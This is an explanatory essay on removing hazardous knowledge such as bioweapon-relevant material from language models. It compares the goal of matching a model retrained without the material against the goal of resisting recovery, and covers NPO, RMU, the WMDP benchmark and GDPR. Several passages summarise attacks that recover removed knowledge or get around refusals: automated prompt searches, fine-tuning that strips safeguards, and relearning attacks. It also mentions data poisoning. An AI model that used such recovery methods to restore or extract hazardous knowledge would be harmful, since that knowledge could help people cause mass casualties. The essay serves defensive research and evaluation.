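# Whether indistinguishability is the right goal for removing hazardous knowledge from language models

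## What removing knowledge from a language model means

Machine unlearning is the study of how to make a trained AI model lose something it has learned without retraining it from scratch. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, trace its motivation to privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gave people a right to have their data deleted. Researchers have since applied it to dangerous knowledge.

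Suppose a developer finds that its language model can answer expert questions relevant to developing biological weapons. The developer wants a model without that knowledge and has to decide what would count as success. One possible standard is that nobody can tell the finished model from one that never saw the material. Another is that nobody can extract the knowledge, or train it back in, with the resources available to them. Much of the literature calls both standards "unlearning", although a model can meet one and fail the other.

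### What a removal method works with

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how probable each next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. During pretraining, the model predicts text from an enormous corpus, and after each batch an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller body of text, for instance to turn the pretrained model into an assistant.

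The knowledge a language model gains in pretraining is distributed and entangled across its parameters, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026). A developer therefore cannot locate the facts about a pathogen and delete them. Retraining the model without the hazardous text would work in principle, but it is usually too expensive for a large model, so most removal methods fine-tune the trained model instead.

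Unlearning methods start from two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose. The retain set contains the training data whose effect the developer wants to keep, or a sample of it. The reference model is a model trained in the same way but without the material to be removed. Developers usually don't build it, but it serves as an ideal for comparison.

In a privacy case, the forget set can be exactly the records belonging to one person, but for hazardous knowledge (knowledge that would materially help someone cause mass harm) it is only a sample from a subject area. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built theirs from biomedical papers and passages on offensive computer security, and wanted a method that could use limited examples to remove knowledge of the whole area. Such a sample does not determine which documents should have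 been left out of the reference model's training data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a policy choice in which a developer who wants a model to give no help with bomb-making must decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry.

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, write the usual objective as

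$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

θ stands for the model's weights, D_f for the forget set and D_r for the retain set. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss ℓ_r rises as it gets worse on the retain set. The number γ, zero or greater, sets how much the retain loss counts. If γ is too low, the optimiser can ruin the model while removing one subject, and if it is too high, almost nothing changes. The formula does not include the reference model, so any resemblance to a model that never saw the material has to be a by-product of reducing these two losses.

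### Two common methods

Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. The simplest choice, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training update to make the forget set less probable. Zhang and colleagues found that this quickly reduces the model's general performance to zero and turns its output to gibberish. The weights keep drifting because updates on a forget example stay about as large even after the model no longer predicts it.

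Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), their remedy, borrows from a training method that learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats every item in the forget set as a rejected answer and does without the preferred one. Its forget loss is

$$\ell_f = \frac{2}{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

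For each prompt x and answer y in the forget set, let r be the probability that the current model gives to y divided by the probability that the original model gave to it. The loss is the average of log(1 + r^β) over the forget set, multiplied by 2/β. Before any update the two models are identical, so r is 1. Updates push r towards zero, where the loss flattens out and its gradient shrinks.

The constant β controls how soon that happens. Differentiating the formula shows that an NPO update is a gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the ratio. This multiplier starts at 1. When an answer has become ten times less probable, the multiplier has fallen to about 0.18 if β is 1, but only to about 0.89 if β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent, with the same tendency to collapse.

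Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a dataset of biographies of 200 invented authors. The model learns about these authors only through fine-tuning, so a true reference model takes little compute to train, and the test measures how closely the treated model resembles it on the forget set. Earlier methods struggled to remove a tenth of the data, while versions of NPO gave reasonable results when removing half or more. Papers on NPO use the term "reference model" and the symbol π_ref for the original model, which can mislead because that model was trained on the forget set.

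Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, leaves the answers alone and works on activations, the intermediate values that a model computes for each token as text passes through its layers. The developer picks one layer, fairly early in the model, and draws a random vector u of length one, which stays fixed from then on. The forget loss is

$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t\in x} \lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert_2^2\right]$$

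where M_θ(t) is the activation at the chosen layer for token t, L is the number of tokens in the passage and c is a scaling constant. In words, the loss is the average squared distance between the activations on forget material and one arbitrary point. Minimising it sends every hazardous passage, whatever its content, towards that same point. The retain loss has the same form, except that the target for each token is the activation that the original model produced there. On harmless text, then, the method penalises any change at all.

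Training changes the weights of only three adjacent layers. When c is large, the activations on forget material become far bigger than normal, and Li and colleagues report that later layers have difficulty processing them. An earlier version of the method steered activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding. When they tested its parts separately, they found that the method worked by making the activations larger, regardless of direction, so they replaced the chosen direction with a random one. They also concede that changing only three layers may obfuscate the knowledge more than remove it.

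Neither NPO nor RMU trains the model to match the reference model. NPO moves the model away from the original without specifying a target, and RMU specifies an arbitrary one. Yoon and colleagues therefore class NPO as output suppression and RMU as obfuscation of internal representations, and would reserve "unlearning" for methods that approximate retraining. Their objection is to the label and does not show that either method fails to protect people.

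A more practical defect of RMU is its imprecision. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises this family of methods for disturbing activations without regard to which features carry the unwanted knowledge, when benign and hazardous knowledge overlap. Li and colleagues' results support this criticism. In Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), RMU cut accuracy on general virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance level, while accuracy on college biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%.

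### How removal differs from refusal and from filtering

Most developers already train their models to decline dangerous requests. This refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves the knowledge in the weights, so a prompt that bypasses the refusal still elicits the answer. Li and colleagues tested whether RMU differs in this respect on Yi-34B, a larger open-weight model. They took one biology question and one cyber question that the model refused, and ran an automated search for text that would make it comply. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps. The model treated with RMU still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. This shows that RMU does something refusal training does not, though two questions and one type of attack are weak evidence that its effect is durable.

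Developers can also filter the pretraining data, removing hazardous documents from the corpus before training. This is the closest anyone comes in practice to building a reference model, and later sections discuss how well it works. People who use someone else's model have no control over this filtering. Li and colleagues add that an adversary can put the information back by fine-tuning. They argue for removing knowledge after training because a company that serves its model over the internet can do this as the last step before release, after any fine-tuning.

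### The WMDP benchmark

To check whether removal has worked, a developer needs a test of hazardous knowledge that is not itself hazardous. The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues published together with RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. (Some sources still cite 4,157, the count in the first release, which the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* describes.) Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of over 200,000 US dollars, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

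The questions are a proxy because a public exam on weapons development would help people who want to build weapons. They cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, and the team removed any that its experts flagged as sensitive. It kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU, which suggests that the public set is a reasonably good proxy for the more dangerous material.

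Each question has four options, so a model that guesses will get about 25% right. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They do not claim that a high-scoring model could help, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a workable sequence of steps. A removal method therefore does well if it brings accuracy on WMDP close to 25% without changing scores on general tests such as MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects. Li and colleagues reported the following results for RMU, in per cent correct:

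| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | WMDP cyber, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

They did not attempt removal in chemistry, where they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

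A WMDP score near 25% shows that the model no longer picks the right answers when asked in the ordinary way, but the knowledge could still be in its weights. Li and colleagues tested for this by training simple classifiers to read the answers off the model's internal activations, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. The score also doesn't show that the model resembles the reference model. A model trained on a lot of ordinary biology and no weapons-related material might well infer some of the answers and score above 25%. Yoon and colleagues make the general point that lower scores are not always better when the standard is a retrained model, and they conclude that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability.

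### Three properties that are easily confused

A treated model is indistinguishable from a reference model if no test can tell them apart. The test may use only the models' answers and probabilities, or it may examine their weights, which makes indistinguishability a far more demanding standard. Removal is durable if attackers who spend up to a stated amount of effort cannot recover the knowledge, either by extraction (getting it out without changing the weights) or by relearning (restoring it by further training). Concealment is about whether outsiders can tell that knowledge was removed, and what that knowledge was.

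A model can have some of these properties without the others, in almost any combination. If a model produced gibberish whenever virology came up, and no amount of further training could repair it, the removal would be durable but the model would look nothing like the reference model. A perfect copy of the reference model might still learn the missing subject quickly from a textbook, as might any model that had never been trained on it. Concealment can accompany complete failure on the other two counts, since a developer could train a model to answer as though the subject were unfamiliar while its weights still held all the knowledge.

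A developer can make a model indistinguishable from the reference model and still announce what it removed and why, so indistinguishability does not require concealment. These are the two ideas most often confused, because a model that nobody can tell from the reference model carries no trace of the removal. Current methods do leave traces, since Chen and colleagues could usually recognise a treated model from its outputs.

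The standards are easily merged, as they are in the work of Shankar and colleagues. They rank defences by depth, from suppressing behaviour, through weakening internal representations, to what they call true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. They hold that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting because attackers may have any level of access, including to the weights. This is a reason to want resistance to attack, and a separate argument is needed to show that equivalence to a retrained model would provide it.

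### Who might test the model

How demanding each property is depends on who is looking. Four kinds of access matter most.

| Who | What they can do |
|---|---|
| A user with query access | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with probabilities |
| A user who can fine-tune | Also train the model on their own data through the provider's service, without seeing the weights |
| A holder of the weights | Read internal activations, alter the parameters and train without supervision |
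| A holder of both the old and the new version | Compare the model before and after removal |

Users with query access may be able to extract hazardous knowledge by prompting the model. Shankar and colleagues think that suppression is enough to stop a casual attempt but too weak to stop a systematic search. They also think that knowing a removal procedure took place helps an attacker, which is one reason discussions of security include concealment.

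Fine-tuning through a provider's service can let a model relearn removed knowledge, but the provider can run the removal method again before serving the altered model. Nobody can do this once the weights are public. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Mistral-7B and then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set, its performance on the WMDP cyber questions recovered. They designed RMU for models that stay behind a provider's interface, and they state that it does not address this risk in open-weight models. A removal method that is adequate for a model served through an interface can therefore be close to useless for one whose weights are released.

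Someone who has the original model's weights already has the hazardous knowledge and gains nothing by attacking the treated model. Comparing the two versions matters more when access to the original is limited, or when the choice of what to delete is itself secret. Li and colleagues propose limited access, in which ordinary users get the treated model and approved researchers may query the unrestricted one. The danger is clearer in a privacy case, because a difference between the two versions may point to the person whose records the developer deleted.

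## The case for matching a model that never saw the data

Supporters of indistinguishability want unlearning to work like deleting a person's record from a database, which leaves the database as it would have been if the record had never been added. In their view, the problem is that the model was trained on certain material, so the remedy is to undo that training. The reference model, which never saw the material, is what a developer would have after undoing it completely.

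### From deletion requests to certified removal

The goal grew out of the GDPR's right to deletion (Article 17, the "right to be forgotten"), which applies on certain grounds, such as when a person withdraws consent.

Erasing a training example from some simple models is as easy as deleting a record from a database. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of k-nearest neighbours, which stores every training example and classifies a new item by finding the stored examples most like it. Deleting a stored example leaves exactly the model that training without it would have produced. A neural network has no such store, because every example adjusts the same weights.

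Cao and Yang took up the problem in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), one of the early papers to use the term. The exact solution is to retrain the model without the forget set, and later work looked for ways to retrain less. A developer can save copies of the model during training, then resume from the last copy that predates the forget set and leave that data out. As Brimhall and colleagues point out, this saves no computation if the forget set includes an example from the first batch. *Forget Me Not?* (2026), by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, describes another technique for an audience of privacy lawyers. The developer divides the training data into separate pieces, trains a small model on each and combines the models' predictions. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model trained on that record. This works better for a single person's records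 than for a subject like virology, which is likely to appear in nearly every piece.

Certified removal, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2020, trades exactness for speed. The developer adjusts the trained model and proves that the result is close to a retrained one, within a stated margin. The method works for linear models such as logistic regression, where the training loss has a single lowest point and a formula can estimate how far that point moves when one example is missing. The method adds random noise to hide the remaining error. Later researchers extended the approach to neural networks.

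### The (ε, δ) definition

The usual way to state the margin uses two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). Let U be the treated model and R the reference model. Both are random, since training normally starts from random weights. The removal method satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R \in S] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[R \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U \in S] + \delta$$

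S can be any property that a test might check, such as "answers this question correctly", so the definition compares the full distribution of models that removal could produce with the distribution that retraining could produce. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and removal is exact. The inequalities express weight-level indistinguishability when applied to weights, and output-level indistinguishability when applied to answers and probabilities. Yoon and colleagues also accept other measures of distance, provided the comparison is always with a retrained model.

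These inequalities come from differential privacy, a standard for protecting individuals in a dataset, which dates to work by Cynthia Dwork in 2006. An algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Differential privacy compares one algorithm's results on two datasets, while certified removal compares two procedures that should produce the same model. One trains on all the data and then removes the forget set, and the other trains only on the remaining data.

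Because of this similarity, a differentially private training algorithm already satisfies the removal definition for a single record. The model depends so little on any one record that a developer could answer a deletion request by doing nothing. This no longer works for a large forget set. When δ is zero, each additional record multiplies the permitted factor by e^ε, so an ε of 0.01 per document becomes 10 for a thousand documents, which allows almost any difference.

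When δ is zero, ε limits how confidently a tester can tell the treated model from the reference model. Suppose the tester receives one model, which is equally likely to be either, and runs any test on it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is the treated model after the test are the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test result if the model is the treated one divided by its probability if the model is the reference. The definition limits this ratio to e^ε, so even odds can rise to at most e^ε to 1, a confidence of e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

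| ε | Largest likelihood ratio | Tester's highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% |

Calling unlearning "certified" means little without giving the value of ε. When ε is 0.1, a tester barely does better than a coin toss at telling the two models apart, but when ε is 3, the tester can be almost sure which is which.

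The definition also limits how often attacks can succeed, because S can be the set of models on which a particular attack works. If the attack works on the reference model 1% of the time and δ is zero, it works on the treated model at most 1.1% of the time when ε is 0.1, and at most about 20% when ε is 3. This limit covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, which a score on a fixed set of questions cannot do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rely on the same reasoning in *SoK*, a survey of ways to stop models from retaining data. They derive a limit on how much knowledge small changes to a model's weights can restore, and extend it to models that have gone through certified unlearning. The protection is relative to the reference model, so an attack that usually succeeds on that model may usually succeed on the treated model as well.

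### Testing for a match

Proofs of this kind are hard to obtain for large neural networks, so researchers mostly rely on tests. Brimhall and colleagues adapt one from cryptography, where a cipher counts as secure if an attacker who chooses two messages can't tell which of them it has encrypted. Their version is a game between a challenger and an adversary:

1. The adversary, who knows how the training and removal methods work, chooses the training data.
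2. The challenger trains a model on the data and hands it over.
3. The adversary chooses the forget set.
4. The challenger makes two further models, one by applying the removal method to the original and one by retraining without the forget set.
5. The challenger hands over both in random order, and the adversary guesses which is which.

A removal method passes if no adversary with realistic computing power can distinguish the resulting model from one that never saw the data more than negligibly better than chance. In one version of the test the adversary receives the models' weights, and in the other it can only query them. Extra conditions on usefulness and efficiency exclude trivial solutions, such as resetting the model to random weights. The adversary chooses the forget set because people requesting deletion under the GDPR choose what to have deleted.

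Brimhall and colleagues played the game with four published removal methods and image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 training images in ten classes. They ran 128 trials for each method at each size of forget set. The adversary was right more than 60% of the time at every size and did better as the forget set grew. It was always right when the forget set was an entire class of 5,000 images.

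One of the four methods was certified, but the adversary identified its models every time, at every noise level tested. This does not contradict the (ε, δ) definition, because the game is stricter. The adversary also holds the original model and can measure how far each candidate has moved from it. Treated models had typically moved much less than retrained ones. Doing nothing, which differential privacy permits, would fail because the adversary would recognise the original. Losing this game matters more for privacy than for biosecurity, since an adversary with the original model already has its hazardous knowledge. Brimhall and colleagues acknowledge that their adversary is stronger than a real one is likely to be. They also prove that some kinds of method can never pass.

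Tests on language models usually compare outputs. TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors on which NPO's inventors tested their method, includes a retrained model for this purpose. For each question about the forgotten authors, the evaluator calculates a truth ratio for both the treated model and the retrained one, comparing the probability the model gives to the correct answer with the probability it gives to wrong ones. The evaluator then checks whether the two sets of ratios could have come from the same distribution, usually with the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative curves. A model that gives every correct answer an extremely low probability does badly on this test, because a model that had never been trained on the authors would give right and wrong answers about equal probability.

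The test compares only one statistic, so two models could have matching truth ratios and differ in everything else. It can also miss a real difference if it uses few questions.

MUSE, another benchmark, measures privacy leakage through membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given example was in the training data. The evaluator scores how well the attack separates the forget set from text the model never saw, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and compares that score with a retrained model's. A departure in either direction counts against the method. Yoon and colleagues observe that MUSE is inconsistent, because its measures of memorised text reward lower numbers without comparing them with the retrained model's. They also name later papers that use TOFU's questions but leave out its retrained model, so a method can score well just by making a model stop answering.

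### The claim to the name "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that approximate retraining. They accept that suppressing dangerous answers is useful, but think "unlearning" implies a stronger guarantee. They also require the developer to specify the forget set precisely.

Yoon and colleagues' best argument concerns derived capabilities, their term for skills that a model gained from the forget set and can use far beyond it. They imagine a developer who trains a model on worked mathematical solutions taken without permission from another company's system, and who must later remove them. A model that refuses to answer those particular problems would pass a test of its answers on the forget set, but it would keep the general mathematical ability it gained from the solutions. Comparing it with a model retrained without the solutions would reveal this,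 because the retrained model would be worse at mathematics. Data poisoning is a real example. An attacker who slips corrupted examples into the training data wants to change how the model behaves elsewhere, and does not care whether it memorises them. Yoon and colleagues cite tests in which existing removal methods often failed to undo this kind of damage.

Yoon and colleagues acknowledge the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model, but reply that the cost of checking a claim does not change what the claim means. They say a developer without a retrained model should use the best available substitute, such as a smaller-scale retraining study or a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the forget set, and state how it falls short. Others object that a retrained model may invent false answers, or may answer correctly because the same facts appear elsewhere in its training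 data. Yoon and colleagues agree that both can happen and consider both acceptable, since the aim was only to undo the influence of certain data. In their view, a developer who wants the model to stay silent regardless is pursuing a different goal. They would tolerate "unlearning" as an umbrella term if qualifiers such as "data unlearning" determined what evidence a paper had to provide.

Yoon and colleagues do not take a position on what developers should aim for, and they treat removing hazardous knowledge as a different problem. Applying their standard to that problem therefore requires separate arguments.

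### Why use the standard for hazardous knowledge

One argument is that the reference model gives developers a stopping point. A removal method can always push a score lower, and the score alone doesn't show how low it should go. If the reference model would score above chance on WMDP by inference from ordinary biology, pushing the treated model down to 25% would damage its knowledge of ordinary biology. Yoon and colleagues offer a rule that covers both removing too little and removing too much. Some influence of the forget set remains if the treated model has a capability that the reference model lacks, but removal should leave alone any capability that both models have.

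The rule still requires judgement, because someone must decide which documents to withhold from the reference model. But that decision comes at the start, when biologists and security experts can argue about the documents, and the rule prevents the developer from redefining success after seeing the scores.

The same rule protects legitimate users. RMU damages general virology knowledge, which medical researchers need, and this would count as a failure under the standard unless the policy was to remove general virology too. The retain loss in current methods gives weaker protection because it covers only text like that in the retain set, while a comparison with the reference model also covers subjects the developer never thought to include. Someone more worried about biosecurity might think the loss of virology is justified. Supporters of the standard can accept this, provided that the developer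 openly widens the forget set and judges the result against a reference model trained without any of that data.

There is also a safety argument for matching the reference model. WMDP samples a subject with a few thousand questions, so it may miss some skills that a model learned from hazardous documents. A model that truly matched the reference, which never saw those documents, would have lost these skills too.

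Finally, a matched model has no conspicuous gap where material was removed. In the experiments by Brimhall and colleagues, most of the removal methods pushed membership inference scores below those of retrained models, because they were designed on the assumption that lower scores are better. RMU overshoots in a similar way, since it leaves a model writing gibberish about virology, while a model never trained on the subject would still write fluent sentences about it. These differences show an observer roughly what was removed, although how much this helps an attacker depends on what else the attacker knows.

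These arguments are strongest when a developer can obtain a good reference model. That is difficult for hazardous knowledge from pretraining, because the relevant text is spread throughout the corpus and no saved copy of the model predates it. The main option left is to retrain smaller models without the hazardous text, but these may be a poor guide to what a much larger one could work out. Undoing the training on particular documents also may not remove the knowledge they contain, because other documents may supply it.

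### What data protection law requires

The GDPR only partly supports indistinguishability as a goal, though papers on unlearning often cite it as the reason for that goal. Article 17 requires a controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data, to erase the data. It does not mention trained models or any comparison with a model that never had the data. Article 5(2) requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply with the regulation's principles, so on its face the law also requires evidence of erasure.

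Indistinguishability may be good evidence that data has been removed. Hutson and colleagues argue that exact and certified methods give a company a record it can defend in an audit. They say a regulator who reads the right to erasure literally should accept nothing weaker, because a filter or a trained refusal leaves the data in the model. But they doubt that a match is always enough. A model that behaves as if it had never seen someone's file may still reproduce facts about that person, or patterns that help to identify them. If the match is genuine, that information must come from other training data, so the removal would have met its goal but left the person exposed.

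European regulators have come closer to setting a standard on a related question. In September 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to make the application of the GDPR consistent across Europe, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), because personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal them.

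For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities should judge both likelihoods against all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They should also review the controller's documentation, which may include evidence that the model resists state-of-the-art attacks. The IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, guidance for privacy professionals, therefore tells companies to document the likelihood of direct extraction.

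This test is much nearer to durable removal than to indistinguishability, because it concerns what people with realistic means can get out of the model. A model that differed greatly from any retrained one could pass it. The test does overlap somewhat with indistinguishability, since the EDPB mentions membership inference as one way to learn something from a model. Even the fact that a person's record was in a hospital's training data can be sensitive. A model that matched the reference would protect against membership inference, but other measures might too.

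The opinion deals with anonymity and does not define when a controller has satisfied a request under Article 17. However, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running a model if the developer can show that doing so involves no personal data. A developer who met the extraction standard might therefore argue that the model contained nothing left to erase, though this is an inference that an authority could reject. The legal texts offer little support for treating indistinguishability as an obligation rather than one way to prove erasure.

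### Why privacy also needs durable removal

If the legal concern is extraction, a privacy method has to withstand extraction attempts. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether current methods do. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and a social insurance number, and trained two open-weight models of seven and eight billion parameters until the models had memorised all these details. They then applied five removal methods to selected facts. An auditor who had full access to the treated model but did not know the selected facts tried to recover them from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

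The most striking case involved a form of gradient ascent with a penalty meant to protect other abilities. The treated model produced nonsense when asked for a postcode and received a perfect score for forgetting, yet the auditor recovered nearly 97% of the postcodes. Training a model to say that it did not know was no safer. Its forgetting score on years of birth fell from 82% to 3% once the auditor tried to recover the answers. NPO resisted recovery better, although a more thorough search still beat random guessing.

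The samples were small. The postcode test involved five people, and its scoring gives credit for each correct character, so 97% means about one wrong character in thirty. The models had also learned the facts through fine-tuning, which may store them differently from pretraining. But the purpose was to find out whether data can remain intact when a model appears to have forgotten it, and a few clear cases are enough for that.

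Hu and colleagues also trained a model without the selected facts and attacked it in the same way. The attack succeeded at around chance level because the model had no memorised values to extract. In this case, a removal method that made a model indistinguishable from this one would also have protected the people concerned.

They do so because nobody can work out one person's insurance number from another's. A model that never saw the number therefore has no other way to get it. Hu and colleagues contrast this with knowledge of how to conduct a cyberattack, which is closely connected to ordinary computer security and which someone may be able to piece together from harmless information. A model that never saw the dangerous documents could still contain much of that information.

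## The case for removal that withstands recovery

Supporters of durable removal judge a treated model by what hazardous knowledge an attacker can get out of it. They fear that people will use this knowledge to harm others, and the harm is the same whether or not the model that supplied the knowledge resembles one that never saw the material.

### Why the worst case counts

A 1% failure rate is more serious in a defence against biological weapons than in a privacy method, which would still protect 99 people out of 100. Stopping 99 attempts out of 100 may not prevent a catastrophe, because one successful attack can kill a great many people. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

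Attackers can share what works, so real attempts are not independent. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Anyone who downloads one of these models can use it without the skill it took to make. A test of removal therefore has to report the most successful attack, because an average over many attacks would hide it.

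Measures designed for privacy can miss knowledge that a model still holds. Membership inference may find no sign of a paper in the training data even though the model has learned the paper's contents from other sources. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) conclude that membership inference is the wrong measure for preventing misuse. They also object to comparing a treated model's answers with those of a model that never saw the material, because the comparison shows how readily the treated model uses its knowledge but not what knowledge it still has.

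In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) accept indistinguishability from a retrained model as the gold standard for unlearning in general, but they set a different criterion for safety. They consider removal to have failed if at least one method can regain significant accuracy on hazardous questions, either without changing the weights or by training on data that contains little or none of the target knowledge. These conditions are meant to ensure that the attacker has not supplied the knowledge, so it must have been in the model all along. Their attacks recovered most of the hazardous knowledge from a model treated with RMU. One successful attack adapted the automated prompt search that RMU had withstood in Li and colleagues' test.

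A high WMDP score does not show that a model could help with an attack, so failing this criterion means only that a developer cannot rely on the removal. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, but they prefer to aim for actual removal because resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) is difficult to measure and easy to overestimate.

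### Testing whether the knowledge is still in the weights

A series of failed attacks cannot prove that the knowledge is gone, since the next attack might succeed. A tester who instead times how fast a model relearns cannot say whether 50 training steps is fast or slow without knowing how long a model with none of the knowledge left would take. Deeb and Roger wanted a test that would distinguish knowledge still hidden in the model from knowledge the attack itself had taught.

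Their definition of removal needs no reference model. It applies to questions whose answers nobody could work out, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If removal is complete, the treated weights would have been the same, apart from chance variation in training, had the other answer been true. In symbols,

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where Y is the answer, θ stands for the trained weights and U for the removal method. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so the equation means that the treated weights reveal nothing about the answer.

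Deeb and Roger estimate this quantity with an attack. The developer chooses facts that are no help in guessing one another, applies the removal method to all of them and divides them at random into two groups, T and V. The attacker fine-tunes the treated model on T and then asks it about V. Training on T cannot teach the model V, because the facts are independent. But if the removal method only gave the model a general tendency to withhold facts of this kind, training on T should undo that tendency for both groups. Any accuracy that the model regains on V must then come from information still in its weights. A developer should look for the removal method U that achieves

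$$\min_{U}\;\max_{\text{Attack}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U(\theta))\big)\right]$$

which is the lowest accuracy on V after the strongest attack, averaged over random divisions of the facts. This puts the worst-case argument into a form that experimenters can approximate.

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, and tried three removal methods: gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell by no more than 5%.

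Three of their four datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: the dates of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects with little in common, and a version of WMDP in which no two questions relied on the same information. The fourth paired invented names with random years of birth, which the model learned through fine-tuning. For each dataset, the attacker trained the model on 628 facts, and the test used 157 others. They ran every test twice, splitting the facts differently each time, which leaves a margin of error of up to about 5.5 percentage points.

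Deeb and Roger measured recovery by dividing the treated model's accuracy on V after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the ratio was at least 88% with every method. This somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing alone scores about 25%. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which is about 79% of the way from guessing to the original score. Even so, most of the knowledge had survived. When they strengthened RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on the knowledge to be kept had dropped to 25%, retraining still brought back much of what the method was supposed to have removed.

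The invented birthdays gave a different result. RMU failed again, but recovery was below 35% for the other two methods, so those models' accuracy after retraining must also have been below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, which means the two methods had removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes to a model that are easy to reverse. One dataset is not enough to confirm this, but the result is a reason to distrust TOFU and similar benchmarks of invented facts as evidence about hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

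They also checked that their test could detect knowledge they knew to be present. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied the removal method only to the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

A model that passes the test may still hold the knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not reveal V. The test also doesn't cover skills such as programming, because a skill is hard to divide into independent facts. This gap matters for biosecurity, since help with a weapon would involve skills as well as facts.

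### Relearning from harmless text

Deeb and Roger's attacker has most of the removed facts, which a real attacker may not. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025; not the team that recovered postcodes in the privacy experiments) tested whether public information would be enough. Their attacker has neither the original model nor the full forget set, and can only fine-tune the treated model, directly or through a provider's service.

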